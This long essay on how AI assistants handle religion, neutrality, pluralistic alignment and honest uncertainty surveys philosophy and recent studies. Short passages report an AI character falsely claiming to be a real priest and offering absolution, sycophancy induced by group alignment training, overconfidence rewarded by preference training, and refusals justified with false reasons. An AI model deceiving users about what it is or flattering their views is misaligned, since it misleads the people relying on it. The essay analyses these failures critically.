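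The researchers wanted direct answers on human rights because they regarded these rights as beyond reasonable dispute. Most readers will agree, but the decision isn't neutral among all worldviews. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to change one's religion, and Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote partly because of that clause. An assistant should help a user think through a conversion, even though doing so takes a side on whether people may convert.

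### Whether assistants change convictions

Neutrality of effect depends on what happens to users after they read an answer. The best evidence comes from politics, where experiments show that models can persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. On conversion, Grok 4.20 had the most lopsided answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the more even. The persuasion and conversion results come from different tasks, but they are a reason not to infer an assistant's effect from the slant of its text. The persuasion experiments are also only indirect evidence about the effect of an assumption that nobody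 set out to argue for, such as one in advice about a funeral.

Persuasion may also weaken beliefs more easily than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people talked with a model that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make people more confident. If the same holds for religion, a model that encouraged half of its users in their faith and challenged the other half just as strongly would leave its users less sure on average.

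Whether it holds for religion is uncertain. Israelsen and colleagues studied the answers, not their effect on people. They found at least mild forms of well-known persuasive techniques in all 28 sampled answers, but their categories were so broad that suggesting a talk with religious leaders could count as an appeal to authority. Religious belief is probably harder to shift than an opinion on housing, because family, ritual and years of habit support it. But about 35% of American adults have left the religious affiliation of their childhood, and the user in the conversion study already felt drawn to another faith.

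Researchers could recruit people already considering a change of religion, randomly assign them cautious, encouraging or balanced answers, and ask a year later what they had decided. They would have to exclude answers they believed to be misleading and tell participants that the advice might vary. Some participants would still make decisions that ended their marriages or estranged them from their parents, so the follow-up should record how their lives had gone as well as which religion they had chosen.

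## Pluralism: giving several worldviews a place

If an assistant can't treat every worldview alike in every respect, its developer can try to give several of them a place. People usually call this pluralism, but philosophers and engineers mean different things by the word.

### Four ideas that share a name

Value pluralism is the view that there are many real goods and that they conflict, so people can lose something important even when they choose well. Comfort and truthfulness can conflict, for example, when a daughter asks whether her dead father still exists. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of value pluralism, argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) that if everyone agreed on the ends of life, only questions about means would remain, and experts could settle those.

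Reasonable pluralism is Rawls's idea that in a free society, informed people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. They disagree because the evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague, and their very different lives affect how they weigh both. This is a claim about people, and it doesn't imply that there are many goods or that nobody is right.

Relativism holds that what is true or good depends on the person or the culture, so a Catholic and an atheist could both be right about the afterlife. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, describes Berlin's central idea as a value pluralism that "does not slip into relativism". Berlin's example of relativism was one person liking coffee and another champagne, with nothing more to discuss. Choosing between mercy and justice is different, because someone who chooses justice can still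 see the value of mercy.

Pluralistic alignment is an engineering aim. It means designing models to represent or serve several value systems, not one average.

A person can hold any one of these ideas and reject the other three.

| Idea | Someone who holds only this one |
|---|---|
| Value pluralism | A judge who thinks mercy and justice are both real goods, expects everyone to agree on how to balance them after enough thought, and wants assistants to teach that balance |
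| Reasonable pluralism | A Catholic who believes that all goods come together in God and wants assistants to teach this, but expects free people to go on disagreeing |
| Relativism | A nationalist who thinks each culture has its own truth and its own supreme good, expects its members to agree, and wants an assistant that teaches only the local one |
| Pluralistic alignment | A developer who thinks pleasure is the only good and that everyone will come to see this, but has customers of many faiths |

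Whether there is life after death is a question of fact, so value pluralism doesn't help answer it, though it may help an assistant decide how to talk to the daughter. The usual reason for an assistant to mention several answers is reasonable pluralism.

### Three designs

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to build a pluralistic model. One takes its name from the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. The table applies each design to the question "Is there life after death?"

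| Design | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents every reasonable answer | Describes resurrection, rebirth, the survival of the soul, the end of existence, and the view that nobody knows |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a stated perspective | Tells a Muslim about resurrection and judgement, and a naturalist that consciousness ends with the brain |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Says yes 70% of the time if 70% of that population would |

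Sorensen and colleagues think that each design suits some uses and that one model may not be able to satisfy all three. Overton pluralism seems the most natural choice when a stranger asks about death, but it has had the least testing. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 29 works that evaluated one of these designs against a defined group of people. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those looked separately at countries or at groups within a country. Developers therefore have little evidence on whether, say, American Muslims would find their own view among those a model presents.

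### Who decides which answers are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The second test depends on which population the developer asks. The view that death is final would pass easily in Sweden but might fail in Egypt, where far more people are devout. Leaving the decision to experts doesn't solve the problem, because philosophers and imams would disagree about which answers are reasonable.

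The largest test of this design, by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let ordinary people define the range. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each for their views on three of 60 questions, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Each person then rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, from 1 to 5, and voted on other people's statements. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4:

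coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41. Even a user who read all eight answers to every question would have missed about 31% of viewpoints.

These scores depend heavily on what counts as a viewpoint. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the software could treat a single person as a group. On diversity programmes, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four viewpoints, but that viewpoint represented 1.7% of participants, or about one person. Weighting viewpoints by how many people held them raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.48. That is still low, so the models leave many people out, though fewer than the main score suggests.

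The score also counts every group's view as reasonable. On gay conversion therapy, Claude covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. Some of the other 11 may be views that an assistant should leave out, and somebody has to decide which.

Adding more views also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that including one group's perspective can make another group like the answer less, and that long answers are harder to read. A grieving daughter may not want to read five accounts of death, however fair they are.

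### Telling people what they already believe

Steerable pluralism avoids a long list of views by answering from the user's own perspective, but users may then hear only what they already think. Suppose 70% of users believe in an afterlife and 30% don't, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers overall match the population, but no user hears a different view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes this as pluralism that exists across conversations but not within any of them.

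There is some evidence that models behave this way without deliberate steering. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' free-form answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Claude hardly changed its advice when users named their country, but a stated belief is a much stronger hint of the user's views. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that personalisation could create an echo chamber around each user if it makes models both more persuasive and easier to sway, though this risk is so far hypothetical.

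Defenders of steering can rightly reply that a Catholic who consults a priest also expects a Catholic answer, but a priest can disagree with her. If she says that her husband has become an angel, the priest may gently explain that in Catholic teaching people don't turn into angels. Unlike a merely agreeable assistant, one that is faithful to a tradition would sometimes correct that tradition's members.

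Faithful steering is also technically hard. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, but not religion. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models picked a given group's answer 29% of the time. A one-line instruction naming the group raised this to only 30%, and DPO training on thousands of preference pairs raised it to 41%. If religious labels work similarly, a user who just adds "I'm a Hindu" may get much the same answer as before.

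The training helped some groups more than others. Models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the training roughly doubled that gap. It also changed how readily the models gave in to users on trivia questions and personal disputes, even though those prompts contained no sign of the user's group. Models became more sycophantic in some cases and less in others, and the pattern differed for each group. A developer who trained a Baptist version and a Buddhist version of an assistant might therefore find that they differed in sycophancy as well as in their views on religion.

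### Answers that vary by chance

A distributional model is useful for simulating a survey but is a strange source of advice. If it answers yes 70% of the time when asked whether there is life after death, a widow who asks twice has a 42% chance of getting one yes and one no (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and neither the evidence nor anything about her would explain the difference.

The developer also has to choose which population the model should match, and a good overall match can hide large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, which can be adapted to a yes-or-no question about death. Suppose 80% of religious people and 20% of non-religious people say yes, so half of all people do. A model that reversed the two figures would still match the whole population exactly, but it would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

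The ordinary training that turns models into assistants already moves them away from this design. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that the distance between Gemma 7B's survey answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance also rose for most of the other models. This may not matter much for an assistant, since users reasonably expect the same question to get the same answer.

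### How well models know a community

To speak for a community, a model has to know what its members think. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on this with 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Lin and Wei used posts from December 2020 to September 2025 and estimated each community's preferences from its votes on comments. The models received a post, a profile of the community and usually about four comments. Three of the tasks were to pick the comment the community liked best, predict how its votes were divided, and write a reply in its style. In the fourth, the models saw how a community had voted and had to pick that community from a list.

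The table shows results for the three non-Qwen models that were best at picking the preferred comment, and for the weakest model overall.

| Model | Picked the preferred comment | Identified the community |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 84% |
| Grok 4 | 37% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 47% |

Random guessing among the four comments would be right about 25% of the time. The better models could recognise a community but were poor at predicting which comment it would prefer. Recognition may be easier partly because the post reveals the community, as a question about the rosary would. Predicting how opinion was divided was harder still, with a rank correlation of at most 0.17 between the predicted and actual order of the comments.

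Votes are an imperfect measure of values, since people also upvote jokes and early comments. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy also fell in small communities, which had less text to learn from, and this could be a more lasting problem. Many religious minorities also have little text to learn from, so steering may work worst for the people with the most reason to want it.

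### What people ask for

Few people explicitly ask for any of these designs. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset when asked how an AI should behave. A researcher coded each answer with a list of values. A second coder, who checked a tenth of the answers, agreed only moderately with the first.

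Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. About 10% wanted a range of sources or viewpoints, which is close to Overton pluralism. Another 12% wanted some kind of customisation, though often only of tone, and 1% explicitly opposed customisation. One person asked for answers in line with their religious views, while 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users.

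People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted verified facts or the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. These requests lead to the same answer about the boiling point of water but to different answers about life after death.

None of the participants asked for help with meaning in life, inner harmony or forgiveness. But they wrote only a few sentences and probably mentioned whatever came to mind first, so this doesn't show a lack of interest. They were also English-speaking online workers, and few were from the Global South. The results give reason to doubt that a single design would please everyone, but they are a poor guide to what people want from an assistant when someone has died.

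### Constitutions written with the public

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a wider range of people should help decide how AI behaves. One way is to let the public write the principles used in training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI and vote on each other's proposals. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on objectivity than Anthropic's did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other such attempt, and note that this one included only US citizens.

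The organisers kept proposals that people with different opinions supported. This works well for rules about honesty or privacy, but on God and death it would tend to remove everything that matters to only some participants, leaving a document that nobody objects to but that contains little about either subject.

Beltoft and colleagues want countries such as Denmark to write constitutions for their own models. Where people still disagree about a rule, they propose that the constitution record a main version and one or more minority versions with the same standing. The same people would draft every version, because a minority version can lose simply by being badly written. For instance, a Danish constitution might require a model to treat the afterlife as an open question, with a minority version that a Catholic hospice could choose for its own patients.

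Somebody still has to decide who takes part and how they settle disputes, and no public process can have authorised those decisions in advance. Beltoft and colleagues accept this and ask designers to be open about it. In their computer simulation of the process, the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deciding committee did not. The simulation addresses sabotage rather than sincere disagreement, and only a trial with real people could show whether devout and secular Danes would accept the same document.

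### Assistants for one faith

A religious community can instead build its own assistant. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, answers from Catholic Church documents and cites them. Gloo is also based on the principle that believers should have tools that share their values. Secular pluralists can support this too, since Mouffe's case for open competition between ideologies applies to it.

The main drawback is that errors carry religious authority. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched an AI character called Father Justin, who wore a priest's collar. Users soon reported that the character claimed to be a real priest and offered absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a priest can give. Within days Catholic Answers had changed the character to a layman called Justin.

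A faith-specific assistant also has to decide who speaks for the faith. This is easier for the Catholic Church, which has an official body of teaching, than for Judaism and Hinduism, which have no single authority. A "Muslim assistant" must either choose among schools of law or present several, which is Overton pluralism on a smaller scale. Small or poor communities may not be able to afford their own assistant, and people who are losing their faith or never had one would still use the general assistants.

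### Religious bodies and a liberal reply

The most prominent recent religious statement on AI is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly because of that letter, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

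In Catholic teaching, "the human person" means someone whom God made in his image and calls to eternal life. On this view, an assistant that treats death as final is mistaken about what the daughter and her father are, as well as about what happened to him.

The Catholic Church can still accept some kinds of pluralism. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council based religious freedom on the dignity of the person, and taught that truth should persuade people by its own force. It did not say that all religions are equally true. A Catholic could therefore accept an assistant that explains several faiths, but not one that calls them equally valid.

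Other religious bodies have also focused on responsibility and fair treatment. Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders declared in 2019 that people can't hand over their moral responsibility to any AI. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM, lists inclusion and impartiality among its principles. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed in 2024. The signatories agreed on these principles despite their different beliefs about God.

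A liberal would take this as support for Rawls, who hoped that people with different worldviews could each find their own reasons to accept the same basic principles. Secular humanists also defend human dignity, but think that morality needs no source outside humanity. On this view, the Church is free to argue its case and build its own assistant, but its account of what a person is shouldn't govern an assistant that everyone uses.

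The disagreement becomes practical when a dying woman asks an assistant whether to end her life early. The Catholic Church teaches that her life is a gift she has no right to end, while many liberals would say the decision is hers. A Catholic can fairly reply that putting her choice first also assumes a view of what a person is. The assistant could explain both positions and leave her to decide, which is what liberals usually recommend. Accepting this is a real concession for a Catholic, but it is easier to make if the assistant explains the Church's reasons as fully as the liberal ones.

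### Whether a list assumes that no view is true

Suppose an assistant says that Christians expect resurrection, Hindus expect rebirth, and naturalists think that death is the end. A believer may object that this list already takes a side. Christians claim that the dead will rise whatever anyone believes, but the list reports only what Christians expect. Presenting the claim alongside its rivals also makes it look like one option among several, as it might look if none of them were true.

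The objection fails logically. The answers about death contradict each other, so they can't all be true, but listing them doesn't imply that they are all false. A historian can list four theories about who started a fire even though one of them is correct. Only a relativist would say that each answer is true for the people who hold it.

People draw conclusions from how something is said. If a doctor lists four treatments and recommends none, the patient will assume that no treatment is clearly best. An assistant that states the age of the universe flatly, but begins every sentence about God with "Christians believe", may suggest that claims about God can't be right or wrong. This impression is stronger when the assistant presents "what science says" separately from a list of worldviews.

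An assistant can avoid much of this by including naturalism in the list, since the claim that nothing survives death goes beyond what any experiment has shown, and by saying outright that these views can't all be right. It can also give people's reasons for believing each one, such as the reported appearances of Jesus after his death, or the way that damage to the brain changes memory and personality. Believers would then see their religion presented with arguments for it, not just as a custom.

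These changes won't satisfy someone who thinks that God has revealed the answer and that it is wrong to set it beside errors, because any list of views treats the question as open for the purposes of the conversation. But treating it as open follows from reasonable pluralism, which most believers can accept because they can see that informed people disagree with them. The more serious shortcoming may be that a list of views doesn't tell the daughter, who asked whether her father still exists, how likely any of them is to be true.

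## Honest uncertainty: what to say when the answer is disputed

An assistant would need a degree of confidence about death, and reasons for it, to tell the daughter how likely it is that her father still exists. Honest uncertainty means stating both. Refusing to answer or hedging every sentence doesn't do that. The options are easier to compare on a more direct question, "Does God exist?"

| Response | Example | Honest if |
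|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I don't discuss whether God exists. I'm happy to help with something else." | The model does decline such questions |
| Withholding a view | "I lean one way on this, but I'd rather not say which. I talk to a lot of people and don't want to sway them." | The model has a stable leaning |
| Reporting disagreement | "Most people belong to a religion, while most academic philosophers lean towards atheism. Thoughtful people have defended both views for centuries." | The facts are right and the selection is fair |
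| Suspending judgement | "I've considered the main arguments, and I don't think they settle the question. I neither believe nor disbelieve in God." | The model's other answers don't assume either view |
| Stating a degree of confidence | "I'd put the chance that God exists at about 30%, mainly because so much suffering seems pointless. The orderliness of the universe counts on the other side, and I could be wrong." | The figure is stable, and the reasons given are what it depends on |

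In the last column, "belief" has the narrow sense of a pattern in what the model does. If a model has no stable pattern on the subject, its only honest options are to refuse to answer or to report the disagreement. Saying that it suspends judgement would not be honest, because that claims a considered position the model doesn't have.

A refusal can also be dishonest if the model gives a false reason for it. When asked whether it believed in God, Claude Sonnet 4 often declined to answer, saying it had no personal beliefs. If its advice to widows consistently assumed that death is final, it would have a belief in the sense used here, and its reason for declining would be false. Reporting disagreement can mislead too. If a user asks "But what do you think?" and a model with a strong leaning just repeats the list of views, the user will probably conclude that it has no leaning.

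Some people would reject every first-person answer in the table because they think a model has no words of its own. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) argues that it is then unclear whose words they are, since many of the striking phrases in its conversations with models didn't turn up in a web search. But an original phrase about God doesn't show that the model has a settled view, so the tests of stability still matter.

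### Believing without enough evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts, and collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford thinks the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his confidence. He concludes that it is always wrong for anyone to believe something on insufficient evidence, partly because beliefs are never purely private and careless believers encourage carelessness in others, a worry that is much greater for an assistant with millions of users.

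William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cares only about the second. A person who waits for proof of God avoids the risk of error but may miss a very important truth. James defended believing without proof only when evidence can't settle the choice and the choice is live (both options appeal to the person), forced (there is no way to avoid choosing) and momentous. In such cases, he thought, leaving the question open is also a decision, made out of fear of error, and it risks missing the truth.

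An assistant can't easily claim James's permission for itself. As far as anyone knows, it has nothing to gain from God or lose by doubting, so the choice isn't momentous for it. James was also defending people's right to take a risk with their own lives, which doesn't give an adviser the right to take that risk for them. But his argument does limit what an assistant should say to a believer. If it tells her she ought to give up her faith until better evidence arrives, it takes Clifford's side in a dispute philosophers haven't settled.

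### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose a theist and an atheist have read the same arguments, are equally clever and honest, and still disagree. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and dispute how much each should move towards the other's view.

David Christensen gives an everyday example of disagreement in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends split a restaurant bill equally and work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been equally reliable in the past. It seems clear that each should lose confidence and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own.

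In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga turns this into a rule:

P(I am right, now that we disagree) = P(I am right | we disagree in these circumstances)

The right-hand side is the probability I would have given before working out the answer. If I thought then that my friend and I were equally likely to be wrong if we disagreed, it is one half. A theist who is 80% confident that God exists and meets a peer who is 20% confident should end up at about 50%.

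Thomas Kelly objects, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the arguments support 20% confidence that God exists. Then the atheist judged them correctly and the theist didn't, and it would be odd if both were now equally reasonable to settle on 50%. Kelly treats the disagreement as one more piece of evidence to add to the original arguments. His view is hard to apply because both people will think they judged those arguments correctly.

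Elga's rule also requires less on religion than it first seems to. He discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and many related moral and factual questions. Each has reason to think, before they discuss abortion, that the other would be wrong if they disagreed about it, so neither counts the other as a peer. A Catholic and an atheist are in a similar position, since they also disagree about miracles, the soul and whether religious experience reveals anything. The rule therefore lets both keep their views.

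Disagreement alone doesn't settle how confident an assistant should be. The assistant also has to decide whose judgement to trust on related questions, and its training may already have given it leanings on those. There may also be no single correct level of confidence. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 70% accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19% rejected it or leaned against it. If the majority is right, an assistant could reasonably be 30% confident in a claim without being able to tell a user that her 90% confidence is unreasonable.

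### Agnosticism as a position

T. H. Huxley, who coined the word "agnostic" in 1869, used it for the principle that people shouldn't claim to be certain without evidence that justifies it. Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, not just a lack of belief. A baby has no belief about God either way but isn't an agnostic, because an agnostic has considered the question and remains undecided.

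Being agnostic about God can affect how an assistant answers other questions. Its advice on a funeral should leave open whether God exists, and it should be able to say what would change its mind. A model that says "I'm agnostic" when asked about God but treats prayer purely as a relaxation technique isn't really agnostic.

Agnostics also disagree among themselves. Some say only that they don't know whether God exists, while others say that nobody can know. The second claim contradicts believers who say they know God through revelation or experience, as well as atheists who think the question is settled. An assistant's answer, phrased to sound humble, can easily make the second claim instead of the first.

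### Whose opinion counts

If an assistant tries to avoid relying on its own judgement by deferring to others, the result depends on whom it asks. Statisticians call this the choice of a reference class.

The usual figures for philosophers come from *Survey Results*, which reports a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. The respondents were mostly academics at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,770 answered the question on God. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a theist, gives the survey's figure for specialists in the philosophy of religion. For everyone else, the best sources are *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) and *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Pew Research Center, 2025).

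| Group | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Accept or lean towards theism | 19% |
| Philosophers of religion | Accept or lean towards theism | 70% |
| Adults in 35 countries | Believe in God (median country) | 83% |
| World population | Identify with a religion | 76% |

If an assistant defers to experts on whether God exists, its answer depends on which experts it follows. It would say that God probably doesn't exist if it followed philosophers as a whole, but that God probably does if it followed philosophers of religion.

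The essay argues that specialists are the relevant experts because they know the arguments best, whereas a leading philosopher of language may hardly have looked at them. The obvious objection is that believers are more likely to choose the field, but the essay replies that selection could also explain the atheism of the wider profession, if religious students find philosophy departments unwelcoming and leave. Both explanations are plausible, and if both are true, we can't infer much from either percentage about the strength of the arguments. Kevin Tobia (2016) also found that philosophers of religion tend to rate arguments more highly when they already agree with the conclusion.

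The figures for the public need as much care. Identifying with a religion isn't the same as believing in God. Evans and colleagues found that only 45% of South Korean Buddhists say they believe in God, while 92% of Brazilians with no religion say they do. The median of 83% is the figure for the middle country, not the share of all people in the surveyed countries. Sweden is at 33% and Bangladesh at 100%. The survey left out China, where Pew Research Center counts 90% of the population as having no religion. Kelly points out that the number of people who hold a view counts for less when they haven't reached it independently. This applies both to a billion people who learned a faith from their parents and to philosophers who learned their atheism from the same teachers.

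Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries* reports that a median of 64% across countries believe in life after death. But the wording of the question itself reflects a particular religious tradition. In India, 43% of adults say there is life after death and 48% believe in reincarnation, so some people who expect to be reborn apparently don't consider that "life after death".

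Choosing an authority on whether God exists requires a view about what kind of question it is. If it is a matter of argument, specialists in the arguments seem the right people to ask. If people come to know God through prayer, a monk may be a better witness than a professor, and if religious experience is a product of the brain, a neuroscientist may know more than either. An assistant can't get this view from experts, because it needs the view to choose them. It can at least name the group it is relying on, instead of saying that "experts" or "most people" agree.

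### How models answer direct questions

Models don't simply repeat the opinion of any of these groups. Lopez-Sola and colleagues report that eight recent models agreed on around half of the 119 positions in the questionnaire, which had 42 worldview questions. The models agreed that biology and environment both shape human nature, which most atheists would accept. But they also agreed that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego, which sounds more like the view of a Buddhist or a mystic. There are no human results for this questionnaire, so nobody can say whether eight people would have agreed more or less.

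A model's direct answer may also be a side effect of training on something else. Kim and colleagues removed the pattern of internal activity that small models from 2024 use when they refuse harmful requests. The models' average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to −0.07 on the scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes). When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with claiming to be conscious, the answer rose to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Belief in God also rose in both cases.

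The researchers conclude that training models to deny being conscious also suppresses spiritual belief. Another possible explanation is that the interventions make models more likely to attribute minds to anything. With the added pattern, the models rated how much technological devices have minds at 6.82 out of 10, while people rated it at 1.86. Under either explanation, the models' original "no" about the afterlife wasn't a conclusion from evidence about death, and a model that presented it as one would mislead its users.

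*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) had a language model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist," from a survey written for philosophers. On average, the imitations' answers differed from the real people's by only a few percent. The imitations were slightly less inclined to think that science describes the world as it really is, and their answers were more coherent. These results don't show what the model says by default, when it isn't impersonating someone.

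None of these studies shows what a current assistant says about free will or objective morality in its own words. Researchers could test this by asking assistants the PhilPapers questions in open form and seeing which group of philosophers the answers resemble. Among philosophers, 59% favour compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Another 19% believe in a free will that determinism would rule out, and 11% think we have no free will. On morality, 62% favour realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and 26% reject it. An assistant that treated "morality is subjective" as the modest, scientific default would be disagreeing with most philosophers.

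### Whether training rewards stated uncertainty

Preference training seems to punish uncertainty, at least on questions with a known answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They compared plain answers with the same answers after an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model should rank the four possibilities like this:

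r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A wrong answer is better if the assistant admits some doubt. All five reward models instead scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones. Hedging a correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers averaged each reward model's internal activity on hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and removed that difference from the activity before the model computed its score. The models then scored plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong. So they already contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had obscured it.

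An assistant trained against such a reward model is likely to learn to sound sure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits Leng and colleagues with identifying this mechanism in 2025. *The Polite Liar* (2025) traces it to raters, who often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. Training data may also contribute. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) notes that the data contain far more successful answers than failures or admissions of doubt. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a small set of components inside models inflates stated confidence, but did not determine at which stage of training they develop.

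The training stage probably affects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning tended to produce well-calibrated confidence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO all produced overconfidence. (A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, for example.) The same paper, a case study of how six frontier models judge an author's age, found that for five of them stated confidence did not predict whether the answer was right. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had given it. If that holds for religion, "I'm 70% sure there is no God" may be better evidence of which assistant gave the answer than of whether God exists.

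Developers can train for better calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. The Brier score penalises a model by the squared gap between its stated confidence, c, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected penalty is:

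q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

A model's expected penalty is smallest when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right, so its best strategy is to report its confidence honestly. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

The method needs known answers, though, and nobody can supply them for questions about God or the afterlife. A developer could train a model on questions that have known answers and hope that its caution carries over, but couldn't check the result against the truth. The developer could check only that the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that death is the end and a 60% chance that something of us survives, at least one figure is wrong.

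Contested questions may also affect training differently. The studies of overconfidence used questions with right answers, whereas PRISM's raters marked down both definite opinions and uncertainty that replaced an answer. Training on both kinds of judgement could make an assistant overconfident on factual questions, such as the date of a battle, and too evasive on contested ones, such as those about God.

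### Whether a model should disclose its leanings

The main argument for disclosure is that an assistant's leaning affects its advice whether or not the user knows about it. A widow who knows that an assistant tends to treat death as final can allow for that when it suggests "letting go", or ask for a different perspective. Disclosure would also put pressure on developers, because users can complain about a leaning they know about.

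One argument against disclosure is that an assistant that says it leans towards atheism may persuade some users, even if it labels the leaning as a bias. Users may also mistake the leaning for a considered judgement based on everything written on the subject. But if the leaning comes from safety training or the example answers used in fine-tuning, it is not evidence about whether God exists. The assistant's report of its leaning may also be wrong.

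These objections apply mainly to a model announcing an opinion. A developer can measure how a model's replies tend to lean and publish the results, and the model can report them when someone asks. It might say, "In tests, my advice about grief usually assumed that death is the end. That probably reflects how I was trained, so I wouldn't treat it as evidence." This lets the widow discount the advice, with less risk of converting her. It works only if the developer has run the tests and repeats them for each new model.

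### Whether constant hedging teaches scepticism

A list of views can suggest that claims about God can't be right or wrong. If an assistant hedges every answer about God, death or morality, users may also conclude that a sensible person doesn't commit to any view. James thought that permanently leaving a question open was itself a choice with consequences. A teenager who discusses religion mainly with an assistant that always hedges might never hear anyone explain why they are convinced of their view.

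The objection is strong against uniform hedging but weaker against uncertainty that varies with the question. An assistant should say plainly what Catholic doctrine holds about purgatory, and that the universe is billions of years old. If a particular argument for or against God fails, it can say so and explain why. It can also explain why some believers and some atheists are certain. A student who hears all this learns that some claims are better supported than others, which a sceptic about everything would deny.

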